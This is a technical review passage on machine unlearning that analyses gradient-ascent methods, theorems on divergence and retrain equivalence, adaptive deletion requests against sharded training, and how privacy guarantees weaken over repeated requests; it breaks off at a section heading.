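Most unlearning methods that developers run on large models have no certificate. These methods raise the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent, usually while lowering the loss on the retain set by gradient descent. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call this family the dominant practical choice, because Newton-style methods need Hessian information that takes too much computation to obtain for large models. A combined *descent-ascent* update applies both steps to the same parameters, so its effect depends on how much the two sets have in common.

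### When the two updates cancel

Chang and Khanna analyse the update close to the trained model. Let $w_k$ be the displacement from the trained parameters after $k$ steps, and let $H_R$ and $H_F$ be the average Hessians of the retain and forget losses at that point. With step size η and weight α on the forget set, the average update is

$$w_{k+1}=\big(I-\eta(1-\alpha)H_R+\eta\alpha H_F\big)\,w_k.$$

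If the forget and retain sets curve the loss in the same direction, each with a curvature of 1, then with a step size of 0.1 and equal weights (α = 0.5), each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 1. The ascent on the forget set cancels the descent on the retain set, so the model doesn't move in that direction.

If the two sets curve the loss in perpendicular directions, descent on the retain set does not counteract ascent on the forget set. Each step multiplies the displacement along the forget direction by 1.05, so it grows about 131-fold in 100 steps. The factor along the retain direction is 0.95, so 0.6% of the displacement remains after 100 steps.

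When the two updates cancel, the model is linearly stable, which Chang and Khanna count as failed unlearning. They count unlearning as successful when the model diverges, meaning that the expected squared displacement grows without limit.

### Escape through noise

Practical updates use small random batches, and the randomness can move a model away from a minimum even when the average update would keep it there. In ordinary descent on 50 examples with one parameter, one random example per step and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.8 if every example has curvature 2. If instead one example has curvature 100 and the others have none, the average is still 2, but a step on the steep example multiplies the displacement by −9 and the other steps leave it unchanged. The squared displacement then grows by a factor of (49 + 81)/50 = 2.6 per step on average.

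*Coherence* measures how far examples share their curvature directions. For the 50 examples above, it is 50 when all have the same curvature and 1 when a single example has all of it. To extend the measure to unlearning, Chang and Khanna pair every retained example $r$ with every forgotten example $f$ and mix their Hessians:

$$D_{rf}=c_r H_r+c_f H_f.$$

The weights $c_r$ and $c_f$ add up to 1 and reflect how much batch noise each set contributes. For sets of equal size they are $1-\alpha$ and α. A large matrix $S$ then compares every pair with every other pair, and the coherence κ is its largest eigenvalue, scaled by the steepest single pair:

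$$S_{(r,f),(r',f')}=\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(D_{rf}D_{r'f'})},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_{r,f}\lambda_{\max}(D_{rf})}.$$

Let $D$ be the average of all the $D_{rf}$, $B$ the batch size, and $n_r$ and $n_f$ the sizes of the two sets. The model diverges if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\kappa}{\eta\,\big(n_f(1-\alpha)\,s_r+n_r\alpha\,s_f\big)},$$

where $s_r=\sqrt{n_r/B-1}$ and $s_f=\sqrt{n_f/B-1}$ measure the batch noise from each set. High coherence raises this threshold, and larger batches raise it too, because they contain less noise. A companion theorem concerns convergence. According to its proof, there are data sets on which the model returns to its original parameters whenever

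$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\;\le\;\frac{2\kappa\,c_r}{\eta(1-\alpha)\left[\kappa+n_f\left(\frac{n_r}{B}-1\right)\right]}.$$

The printed theorem has $c_r$ in the denominator and omits the factor $1-\alpha$, but the derivation supports the version given here.

Chang and Khanna's measure does not support their interpretation of high coherence as a sign that the forget and retain sets overlap and that the sets' updates will cancel. With equal set sizes and weights and identical examples within each set, κ is $n_r n_f$ when the two sets curve the loss in the same direction and $\sqrt2\,n_r n_f$ when the directions are perpendicular. The coherence is therefore higher in the perpendicular case, where the model escapes. $D_{rf}$ adds the two curvatures because random fluctuations accumulate whatever their sign, so it does not capture the cancellation in the average update, which subtracts one curvature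 from the other.

The divergence theorem does not cover the perpendicular case, for the same reason. With 50 examples in each set and batches of one, it requires $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ to be at least 143, but the actual value is 0.5. The displacement still grows by 5% per step because of the average update. The theorem omits this update, although an earlier lemma in the same paper includes it.

The convergence theorem is also weaker than it looks. Its proof constructs a data set in which every forgotten example has zero curvature, so it involves no ascent. Chang and Khanna describe the two thresholds as matching up to constant factors, but when the sets have equal sizes and weights and coherence is low, the ratio between the thresholds grows roughly with the square root of $n_r/B$. With 50 examples per set and a batch size of one, the ratio is about 5.

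They tested both thresholds by simulating the linear update with 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples. They kept the average curvature at 2 and varied how many examples shared one direction. A run counted as divergent if the displacement grew 1,000-fold within 1,000 steps. The observed boundary followed the thresholds closely, especially for batches of 10 or more. This is good evidence about batch noise, but the simulation did not vary how much the sets overlap, because both had the same curvatures throughout.

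### Why memorised examples may be easier to forget

A network can fit a photograph using features that other photographs share, or using details found only in that one. Chang and Khanna call the second kind of fitting *memorisation* and argue that it makes unlearning easier.

Each example in their theoretical model has two parts. One is a fixed signal multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the other is random noise. A two-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations learns to predict the label. If the signal is strong, the network can use it to fit all the examples, so the examples curve the loss in similar directions. If the signal is weak, the network has to fit the noise. Random noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples share few curvature directions and coherence should be low.

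The intuition is sound, but the theorem adds little to it. The theorem divides an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $S$ by an upper bound on the steepest pair, and a ratio of two upper bounds does not bound the ratio of the quantities themselves. The ratio of bounds also changes by at most a factor of two between very weak and very strong signals, while real differences can be much larger. For 25 retained and 25 forgotten examples with equal weights and curvatures, κ is 625 if all of them share a direction and about 49 if each has its own.

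The experiments are more informative. Chang and Khanna trained the small network on 50 examples, varying the signal strength and the number of input dimensions, then ran 90 descent-ascent steps to make it forget half of them. The final forget loss was highest in the settings where the network had fit its training data but failed on new data.

They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, and unlearned 10% of the training set.

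| Steps | Forget loss, noise variance 0.1 | Variance 0.3 | Variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 450 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 5.58 |

The model clearly lost its fit to the noisiest photographs sooner. The difference between the two lower noise levels is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which at step 450 was 2.3 for variance 0.1 and 1.3 for variance 0.3.

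### From leaving the minimum to unlearning

The theory assumes that each example has a zero gradient at the trained model. Chang and Khanna defend this by pointing out that large networks can fit all their training labels. But then the average gradient over the retain set is also zero, so the trained model is already a stationary point of the retain loss, and further training on the retained data would leave it unchanged. If the loss were strongly convex, the trained model would be exactly the retrained model, and any change to it would be an error.

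A network may have many minima of the retain loss, so retraining from a fresh start could end elsewhere, but the theory does not show that descent-ascent leads there. In the perpendicular example, the 131-fold growth preserves the sign of the initial displacement, which Chang and Khanna draw at random. That sign therefore determines whether the model moves towards the retrained one or away from it.

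The assumption also fits some losses poorly. When a model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, the logistic loss has a slope and a curvature of about 0.001 each with respect to the network's output. The ignored slope therefore outweighs the curvature term until the output has changed by about one unit.

A second assumption is local linearity, meaning that the Hessian is constant. This may be reasonable close to the trained model, but the parameters soon leave that region as they diverge, and the equations then no longer describe their path.

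Chang and Khanna reply that many earlier papers judge unlearning by forget loss or by distance from the original model, and that these measures correlate with privacy risk. Neither measure compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the unlearned network's loss of 5.58 means it gave the correct classes far less probability than uniform guessing across the ten classes, which would have a loss of 2.3. A network retrained on the other 90% of the photographs would probably classify many of the forgotten ones correctly.

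### How well a retrained model does on the forget set

For a randomly chosen forget set, the right level of performance is easy to state. The retrained model has never encountered those examples, so they are as good as test data to it. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise with a standard inequality for averages. If the forget set has $m$ examples, then

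$$\Pr\big(|\text{test accuracy}-\text{forget accuracy}|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2mt^2}$$

for the retrained model. With 1,000 forgotten examples, a gap of 5 percentage points or more has a probability of at most 1.4%. With 100 examples the formula gives 1.2, which is no restriction, so the result is useful only for fairly large sets.

Suppose a classifier scores 100% on its training data and 92% on test data. If it successfully unlearns a large random subset of the training data, its accuracy on that subset should fall to about 92%. A little gradient ascent on the subset may help, but pushing accuracy below that level moves the model away from the target. It is also likely to lower test accuracy, because the forgotten examples resemble the test data.

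This may also explain part of the memorisation result. A network that memorises noise does badly on new data, so a network retrained without the forgotten examples would also do badly on them. Ascent does less harm in that setting because raising the loss on those examples is, up to a point, the correct change.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt certified and influence-based methods from their criticism because those methods do not aim to worsen performance on the forget data. The Newton step and VRU raise the forget loss, but only as much as the estimated effect of the deletion requires.

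### Moving in the wrong direction

Random forget sets overlap with the retain set by construction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues studied other kinds of overlap in a simplified logistic regression with the exponential loss $e^{-y\hat y}$ and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ on each weight. The descent-ascent objective is the average retain loss minus the average forget loss, plus the penalty.

The simplest case has one feature and identical examples, all with $x=1$ and $y=1$. Deleting some of them does not change the average loss, so retraining returns the original weight, which is about 1.75 for λ = 0.1. In the descent-ascent objective, the two averages cancel, as in the parallel case above, leaving only the penalty, which is minimized at zero. Unlearning therefore removes everything the model had learned, even though the original model already matched the retrained one.

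In the next case, each example carries one of several features, and examples with different features do not interact. Let $p_D$, $p_R$ and $p_F$ be the share of examples with a given feature in the full data, the retain set and the forget set. The weight of that feature solves $we^w=z$, where $z$ is

$$\frac{p_D}{\lambda}\ \text{(original)},\qquad \frac{p_R}{\lambda}\ \text{(retrained)},\qquad \frac{p_R-p_F}{\lambda}\ \text{(descent-ascent)}.$$

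Suppose a developer wants to remove the influence of 100 of 1,000 examples. The feature occurs in 300 of the 900 retained examples and in 15 of the 100 to be forgotten, and λ is again 0.1. The original weight is 1.08. Retraining raises it to 1.10, because the feature is slightly more common in the retain set than in the full data. Descent-ascent lowers it to 0.81. The developer cannot avoid this harm by stopping early, because the first step already moves the weight in the wrong direction.

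This happens when the feature is less common in the forget set than in the retain set, but not too rare. In the example, that means it appears in about 3% to 33% of the forget set. The main text of *Ascent Fails to Forget* gives only the upper limit, and the lower one is in the proof. Below this range, descent-ascent moves the weight in the right direction. Above it, the retrained weight is lower than the original, so ascent starts in the right direction but overshoots. The objective then has no minimum, and a long run can push the weight towards minus infinity.

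The same failure can occur when the overlap is partial. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues gave retained examples the features $(1,\epsilon)$ and forgotten ones $(\epsilon,1)$, then calculated numerically which forget set sizes force both coordinates to move the wrong way. The smallest size that meets their condition grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so harm is no longer guaranteed when the examples become perpendicular.

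Later training on the retain set may not repair the damage from descent-ascent. In one counterexample, a small non-convex classifier is trained on 14 points at four locations and must forget two of the four identical points at one location. The best boundary for retraining on the remaining 12 points classifies 11 of them correctly. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at the same location, so that location no longer affects the objective. The best boundary for this objective classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. It lies in a separate valley of the loss, and ordinary descent on the retain set may not move the model out of it.

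The logistic-regression examples give the average forget loss and the average retain loss equal weight, so with 900 retained and 100 forgotten points, each forgotten point counts nine times as much as a retained one. In the four-location classifier, a forgotten point counts the same as a retained point. Weighting the forget set less would reduce the harm in these examples, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that they can construct a counterexample like the four-location classifier for any fixed ratio.

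### Ascent on image networks

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tried ascent alone and descent-ascent on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones, using a distance called KLoM. They ran many combinations of settings on several kinds of forget set.

The hardest forget sets contained the photographs that most influenced the network's predictions, and every run on these either left the network close to its original state or badly damaged it. On sets of random photographs, some ascent runs made the network behave more like a retrained one on the forget set, but much worse on other data. On another set of influential photographs, amounting to 0.2% of the training data, some descent-ascent runs worked without breaking the network and used about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

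Ascent seemed to succeed when it had only ten random photographs to forget. Some runs matched retraining well, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Choosing the best run by comparing them all with retrained networks uses information that a developer trying to avoid retraining doesn't have.

The experiments show that ascent is unreliable on these networks, but they are weaker evidence that overlap is the main reason. Random photographs come from the same distribution as the retained ones, yet they were easier to unlearn than the most influential photographs, so influence may matter separately from resemblance. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues do not settle which kinds of correlation are most harmful, and suggest measuring how strongly forgotten examples influence predictions on retained ones.

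### How far the outputs end up from retraining

Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the error that ascent leaves in a model's outputs. They study the objective

$$R(w)-\rho F(w),$$

where $R$ and $F$ are the retain and forget losses, both divided by the total number of examples $n$, and ρ sets the strength of the ascent. At ρ = 0 the minimum is the retrained model. For linear regression, the outputs on any inputs $X_a$ differ from the retrained model's by

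$$\frac{\rho}{n}K_{af}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f,\qquad K_{af}=X_aH_r^{-1}X_f^{\top}.$$

Here $e_f$ contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set, $X_f$ contains the forgotten inputs, and $H_r$ is the Hessian of $R$. The matrix $K_{ff}$, the *forget self-leverage*, is large when few retained examples constrain the model in the directions of the forgotten inputs. The *retain cross-leverage* $K_{rf}$ describes how changes aimed at the forget set affect outputs on the retain set.

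In the one-number model with records 2, 4, 6 and 8, the trained value is 5, and deleting the 8 should give 4. $K_{ff}/n$ is 1/3, and the retrained model's error on the deleted record is 4 − 8 = −4. With ρ = 1 the formula gives a gap of −2, so the minimum is at 2, which is twice as far from 4 as the original value was, and on the other side. The run passes 4 on the way, but the developer can't tell from the objective that it should stop there. At ρ = 3 the ascent cancels all the curvature, so no minimum exists.

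The gap is zero if the retrained model predicts every forgotten example perfectly. Otherwise, ascent generally amplifies the retrained model's errors. The developer can calculate $e_f$ without retraining by multiplying the original model's errors by $I+K_{ff}/n$. In the example, the original model's error is −3, so $e_f$ is −3 × 4/3 = −4.

For neural networks the formula is a local approximation. Zhao and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on a small network trained on 4,000 handwritten digits. In one test, they used the methods to make the network forget every image of one digit. Four methods produced almost the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and zero accuracy on the forgotten digit. But the average difference between their raw outputs on the forget set and the retrained network's varied by a factor of about 58 across the four methods.

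SimNPO, a method that weakens the ascent on an example as its loss rises, came closest to retraining. In this test, its settings reduced the weight of the ascent to about 0.0001, so it was training almost entirely on the retain set. NPO, a related method, behaved the same way with SimNPO's setting. A method that removes the part of the forget update that would interfere with the retain set had the largest gap of the four, so removing interference does not ensure a match with retraining.

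The approximate formula predicted the pattern of output differences well for mild ascent, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 on the forget set and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained images. Those runs started from the retrained network and stayed very close to it. When a run starts from the original network, as real unlearning does, it can reach a different solution where the prediction fails. The formula was also uninformative for ascent without a retain term.

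On a one-billion-parameter language model, a version of the leverage calculation that needs less compute gave some indication of which retained examples unlearning would disturb most. The rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.49, about as good as those from each example's loss or gradient length. The scores did not predict the size of the gap.

### Distance and interference

Ascent has the most trouble when the forget and retain data are similar, because it depends on changing the outputs for forgotten examples without changing the outputs for retained ones. Dissimilar data are harder for the certified methods in the previous section, which have to cover or hide the distance between the original and retrained models.

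Zhao and colleagues' formulas give both quantities for a small regression. Suppose it has 100 records and a weight penalty of 0.01, and the 99 retained records all have the input (1, 0). The record to forget has either the same input or the input (0, 1). In both cases, the retrained model's prediction for that record is wrong by 1.

| | Same input as the retained records | Input of its own |
|---|---|---|
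| Change in its prediction after retraining | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Ascent strength ρ that doubles its error | 50 | 0.5 |
| Resulting change in each retained prediction | 1 | 0 |

When all the records share an input, the other 99 already determine the model almost completely. Retraining without the forgotten record barely changes the model, so a certified method has only a small difference to mask. Doubling the error on the forgotten record takes gradient ascent a hundred times stronger than when the input is not shared, and it shifts every retained prediction by the same amount.

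When the forgotten record has an input of its own, it alone determines one of the model's two parameters. Retraining without the record moves that parameter by 0.5, fifty times as far as in the first case, so noise meant to hide the difference must be about fifty times larger. Ascent doesn't change the retained predictions, but its result can still differ from the retrained model. At ρ = 0.5, the prediction for the forgotten record is wrong by 2 after ascent, compared with 1 for the retrained model and 0.5 for the original.

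## Staged training, repeated requests and the missing retrained model

The theorems above concern one training run on one data set, and usually one deletion request. In that setting, "the model retrained without the data" has a clear meaning. But developers build language models in stages, and people request deletions over months or years, sometimes because of something the model has already revealed about them.

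### Which retrained model?

*Pretraining* fits a language model to a huge collection of text. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on sample requests with good answers. In *preference learning* and *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced and minimises a different loss on different data.

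Staged training weakens the convex proofs in the same way that stopping early does. A model that has just finished a later stage is generally not at the minimum of the loss on all the data together, so the forget and retain gradients do not fully cancel. The leftover gradient loosens the distance bound.

Later training data can also carry traces of earlier data. Suppose a developer's first model is the average of the records 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is 5. The developer uses it to generate one synthetic record, a 5, and then trains a second model on that record and two human ones, 1 and 3. The second model is also an average, so it equals 3. Someone now asks the developer to delete the 8.

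| What the developer does before retraining | Synthetic record | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Removes only the 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Removes the 8 and has the new first model write the synthetic record again | 4 | 2.67 |
| Removes the 8 and the synthetic record | None | 2 |

The usual definition corresponds to the top row. The second model's training data never contained the 8, so the developer can satisfy the definition with ε = δ = 0 by leaving that model unchanged, even though the 8 still affects it through the synthetic record.

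Rerunning the whole chain comes closest to a world in which the record never existed, but it may be impossible. Human raters scored answers that the old model wrote, and a retrained model would write different ones, which nobody has scored. Discarding everything derived from the record avoids that problem, but the developer must know what was derived from it. If the deleted document was in the pretraining data, that includes every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' definition permits a looser standard, under which any model produced without the forget set qualifies, even an untrained one.

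Texts written by other companies' models raise the same problem. For *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) built a small tuning pipeline with four data sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one of them and reworked the solutions in another. If OpenAI removed a document from GPT-4o, those texts would still contain any trace the document had left in them.

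### Two orders, one unlearning rule

Even with fixed data, the order of the stages affects the trained model. Yu and colleagues ask whether one unlearning rule can bring models with different histories to the same retrained model. Their goal, *retrain equivalence*, requires the squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, averaged over a set of test inputs, to stay below a tolerance. They consider *local* rules, which use only gradients on the forget set and do not depend on the model's training history.

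Their theorem concerns linear regression in two stages. A stage with inputs $X$ and outputs $y$ minimises

$$\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert w-w_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2,$$

where $w_{\text{prev}}$ is the model from the stage before and μ sets how strongly training holds on to it. One model trains on data set A and then B, the other on B and then A. Both then go through the same number of gradient ascent steps on the same forget set.

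In a version with one parameter, let A be the single record 4 and B the single record 8, with training starting from zero. With μ = 1, each stage moves the model halfway to its record. The order A, B gives 2 and then 5, while the order B, A gives 4 and then stays at 4. If the developer wants to forget the 8, retraining consists of stage A alone and gives 2 for either history.

With a step size of 0.05, each ascent step multiplies a model's distance from 8 by 1.1. The model that starts at 4 passes the target between steps 4 and 5, and the model that starts at 5 passes it between steps 7 and 8. After 7 steps they are at about 0.2 and 2.15, and after 50 steps they are 117 apart. A developer who knew the history could choose when to stop for each model, but no single number of steps works for both.

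The general proof has three steps. Yu and colleagues first show that the two orders almost never produce the same model. The difference $\Delta_0$ between the resulting models depends linearly on the training outputs, and for data from continuous distributions it has a non-zero component along the forgotten inputs with probability 1.

Next, they subtract one model's ascent update from the other's. The forgotten outputs appear in both updates and drop out, which leaves

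$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{m}X_f^{\top}X_f\Big)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where η is the step size, $X_f$ contains the $m$ forgotten inputs and $t$ counts the steps. Along the forgotten inputs, the matrix in brackets stretches the difference at every step. In all other directions it leaves the difference unchanged.

Finally, they show that test predictions register the growing difference if there are at least as many test inputs as forgotten ones. From some step onwards, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

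$$\frac{\sigma^2\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4N}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $P\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial difference along the forgotten inputs, ρ is its average rate of stretching, $N$ is the number of test inputs, and σ is the smallest change in the test predictions that a unit change in those directions can produce. Once this quantity exceeds four times the tolerance, no single target can be within tolerance of both models, by the triangle inequality.

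### How much the theorem rules out

Yu and colleagues sum up their findings as an "impossibility triangle": an unlearning method for a model trained in stages can be local, ignore the training history or achieve retrain equivalence, but not all three. Their proof doesn't establish this for every local method, because it covers only gradient ascent on a squared loss in a linear model. The linear model is as much an idealisation here as in the positive theorems.

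The amplification also depends little on staged training. The second step of the proof applies to any two models that differ along the forgotten inputs, including two runs of the same pipeline with different random seeds. The proof never uses the assumption that the models were trained on the forget set.

The impossibility also depends on the choice of target, since it holds only if retraining must give the same model whatever the order of the stages. In the one-parameter example, both histories share a target because forgetting the 8 removes a whole stage. If the forget set were only part of A, the developer could rerun the stages in their original order. The two histories would then have different retrained models, so two unlearned models that disagree might both be right.

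Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified procedures with stronger assumptions. Retained data can remove the dependence on the starting point. In the example, gradient descent on the record 4 brings both models to 4 because the retained loss has only one minimum. Rerunning stage A would give 2, because that stage also keeps the model near its starting point of zero. A certificate built on such a minimum therefore compares the unlearned model with the result of a single run, not with the output of the staged pipeline. The clipping and noise procedure of Koloskova and colleagues also works from any starting model, however many stages produced it, but it cannot remove what derived texts in the retain set put back.

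### Path dependence in language models

The experiments test whether training history matters in real networks within the few steps that developers would take. Yu and colleagues tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four data sets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or fourth, while the other three kept their order. They then made each model unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two damped variants, NPO and SimNPO. Retraining without the refusals would follow the same procedure for all four histories, so a single target makes sense here.

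The table gives the *forget score*, which is the fall in the average log probability of the trained refusal and 20 paraphrases after one epoch of gradient ascent.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
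| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

All five models forgot the refusals least when they had learned them last, which Yu and colleagues call the *recency effect*. For the largest Qwen model the score is negative, so the refusals became more likely on average. The effect appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues mention one exception in the text, SimNPO on the smaller Qwen model, but their results show a second, SimNPO on the larger one.

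The one-parameter example also has a recency effect. The model that learned the 8 last ends up closer to 8, where the loss on that example has a gentler slope, so gradient ascent starts more slowly. This cannot fully explain the language model results. In the two smaller Llama models, some pairs of training histories gave nearly identical initial predictions on both the refusals and the retained questions, yet the models diverged during unlearning.

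History also affected how gradient ascent changed other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed by between −23 and +6 percentage points across the four histories of the 14B Qwen model, and by between +12 and +36 for the 13B Llama model. Yu and colleagues describe these changes as degradation, but by their own table's convention the Llama model improved under every history, which they do not explain.

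A smaller experiment tested whether making a model unlearn one wording of an answer also suppresses another. The researchers took 40 unsafe requests and wrote three responses to each: a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three sets of responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one compliant wording. In four orders, only that wording became unlikely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the alternative wording also became less likely, and both ended up less likely than the refusal. One base model and 40 requests are too few to establish a rule, but all six trained versions would have passed a test that checked only the targeted wording.

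These results extend the theorem because the divergence appears within a few steps, long before exponential growth would matter, and also occurs with NPO and SimNPO, which the proof does not cover. It persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate and its schedule on the smaller Qwen model. However, they never trained the model without refusals, so the experiments show how far the histories diverge from each other but not how far any of them ends up from retraining. Most settings also had only one run. When the researchers repeated the smaller Qwen experiment with four random seeds, the spread between seeds was narrow at first and widened with further unlearning. Some of the later differences between histories may therefore come from chance variation that was amplified in the same way.

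### Requests that respond to the model

Deletion requests often depend on the model too. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a user who sees no problem with a new language model and requests nothing. After other people's deletions change the weights, the model begins to repeat her personal information, and she asks the developer to delete that information. Her request is *adaptive* because it depends on models the developer has already released.

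Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that such requests can break even exact unlearning. Their example uses SISA, which divides the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote of the models' predictions. Suppose the data contain two copies of each of 300 different records, and the developer randomly assigns the 600 copies to three shards. Each shard's model gives the right label for records in its own shard and a dummy answer for all others. The majority vote is then right for exactly those records whose two copies are in different shards, about 200 of the 300.

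Someone who sees these predictions requests the deletion of every record that the ensemble gets right. About 100 pairs remain, each with both copies in one shard, so the updated ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would randomly reassign the copies to shards, and the new ensemble would get about 67 pairs right. The probability that it would get none right is $3^{-100}$, or about $2\times10^{-48}$, so the inequality would need an ε of about 110. For requests chosen in advance, the same procedure satisfies the inequality with ε = 0.

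SISA's guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on the model's predictions, because SISA assigns records to shards at random during training and keeps that assignment afterwards. Its proof assumes that the assignment is independent of the requests. But the predictions reveal the assignment, so requests based on them can leave a set of records whose assignment would be unlikely if they were assigned afresh. Methods that draw their randomness only after a request arrives, such as the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues, do not have this weakness.

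Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA when it was used to train neural networks on three image data sets and the shard models themselves were published. Networks tend to be overconfident about their training examples, so the attackers guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. They then requested deletion of the images they had assigned to half of the shards. Under full retraining, those shards would be the less accurate half in 50% of trials. The observed frequency clearly differed from 50%, which rules out exact unlearning for these requests.

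Their repair uses differential privacy to protect the training randomness instead of the training data. The developer publishes only noisy votes, so changing one shard's random choices barely changes the distribution of what users see. Requests based on the votes therefore reveal little about the assignment. Even given the requests, the assignment is distributed almost like a fresh draw, so the guarantee for fixed requests carries over with somewhat larger ε and δ.

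The resulting guarantee is very weak. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the total privacy loss of the published votes with respect to the randomness, and $k$ the number of shards. Up to constants, the theorem adds $\varepsilon_p^2k$ to ε and at least $e^{-\varepsilon_p^2k/2}$ to δ. Keeping the addition to δ at 0.00001 requires $\varepsilon_p^2k$ to be about 23, and an ε of 23 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of ten billion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants make the theorem uninformative in most realistic settings. But in their experiments, modest noise during training defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly, so the remedy may work better than the theorem guarantees.

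### When even retraining leaks

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) argues that retraining is the wrong standard when deletion requests are adaptive. In its example, the model is the sum of its records. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, which sums to −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, which sums to 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does.

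In the first case only the 2 remains, and in the second only the −2. An observer who knows how people react can tell from the final model whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, without having seen the original model or the requests. This is possible even though the developer retrained perfectly, because the deleted record determined who else left and so which records remained. Synthetic text also makes the retain set contain information about the forget set, even without adaptive users.

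Chourasia and Shah therefore compare the unlearned model with any random model that is independent of the deleted record. They prove that differential privacy for the *remaining* records is enough to turn a guarantee for fixed requests into one for adaptive requests. If fixed requests cost $\varepsilon_d$, the privacy loss for remaining records is $\varepsilon_p$, and requesters have seen $p$ released models, the total is

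$$\varepsilon_d+p\,\varepsilon_p.$$

These values measure Rényi divergence, which is on a different scale from (ε, δ). With $\varepsilon_d=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_p=0.5$, the value for ten observed releases is 5.1. The paper also shows that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary. An unlearning step that works only on the forget set cannot provide it, because information leaks through the records of people who have not requested deletion.

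Researchers still mostly avoid the problem with assumptions that rule it out. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) certifies each request in a stream at its own privacy level, but it assumes that requests are independent of the released models. It also assumes that the other requests would have had the same distribution if the deleted records had never been in the training set. This second assumption fails in Chourasia and Shah's example.

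### How ε adds up

Repeated requests weaken a certificate even when the requests don't depend on the model. Suppose each unlearning step satisfies the inequalities when it starts from a properly retrained model. After one request, the model is within (ε, δ) of retraining. The next step starts from this unlearned model, so by post-processing its result is within (ε, δ) of what the same step would have produced from the retrained model. That result is within (ε, δ) of retraining without either set of records. The two values of ε add, and δ grows slightly faster.

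After 10 requests at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is ε = 5 and δ = 0.0023. After 20 requests, ε is 10 and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000.

The argument gives weaker guarantees to people whose deletion requests come later. After the first request, the model is within (ε, δ) of one trained without the first person's records. Everything done later is post-processing of that model, so the first person's protection stays at ε = 0.5. For the tenth person, the argument guarantees only ε = 5. The first person's protection also depends on the developer keeping nothing else that reflects the deleted records. Chourasia and Shah construct a method that satisfies the usual definition at every release but keeps a hidden state between requests, and the releases together eventually identify the deleted record.

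Developers can respond by rationing deletions. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) divides a fixed privacy allowance equally among a planned number of deletions and rejects any further requests. Under the form of differential privacy it uses, the noise added at each deletion grows with the square root of the planned number, so planning for 100 deletions makes the noise at each one ten times larger than planning for one. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) instead adds up the error bound as requests arrive, retrains from scratch when the total reaches its limit, and then resets the total. Batching requests also uses less of the allowance, but the people who made them have to wait.

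Some methods avoid the accumulation by erasing more at each step. Chourasia and Shah run noisy gradient descent on the remaining data after every request, with enough noise to give those data differential privacy. For convex losses with a weight penalty, the same noise reduces what the model retains of the deleted records, and the guarantee stays at $\varepsilon_d$ for any number of requests fixed in advance. With a penalty of 0.01 and a smoothness constant of 1, making $\varepsilon_d$ a tenth of $\varepsilon_p$ takes about 930 steps per request, and each step passes through all the remaining data.

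## What an outside test can confirm or refute

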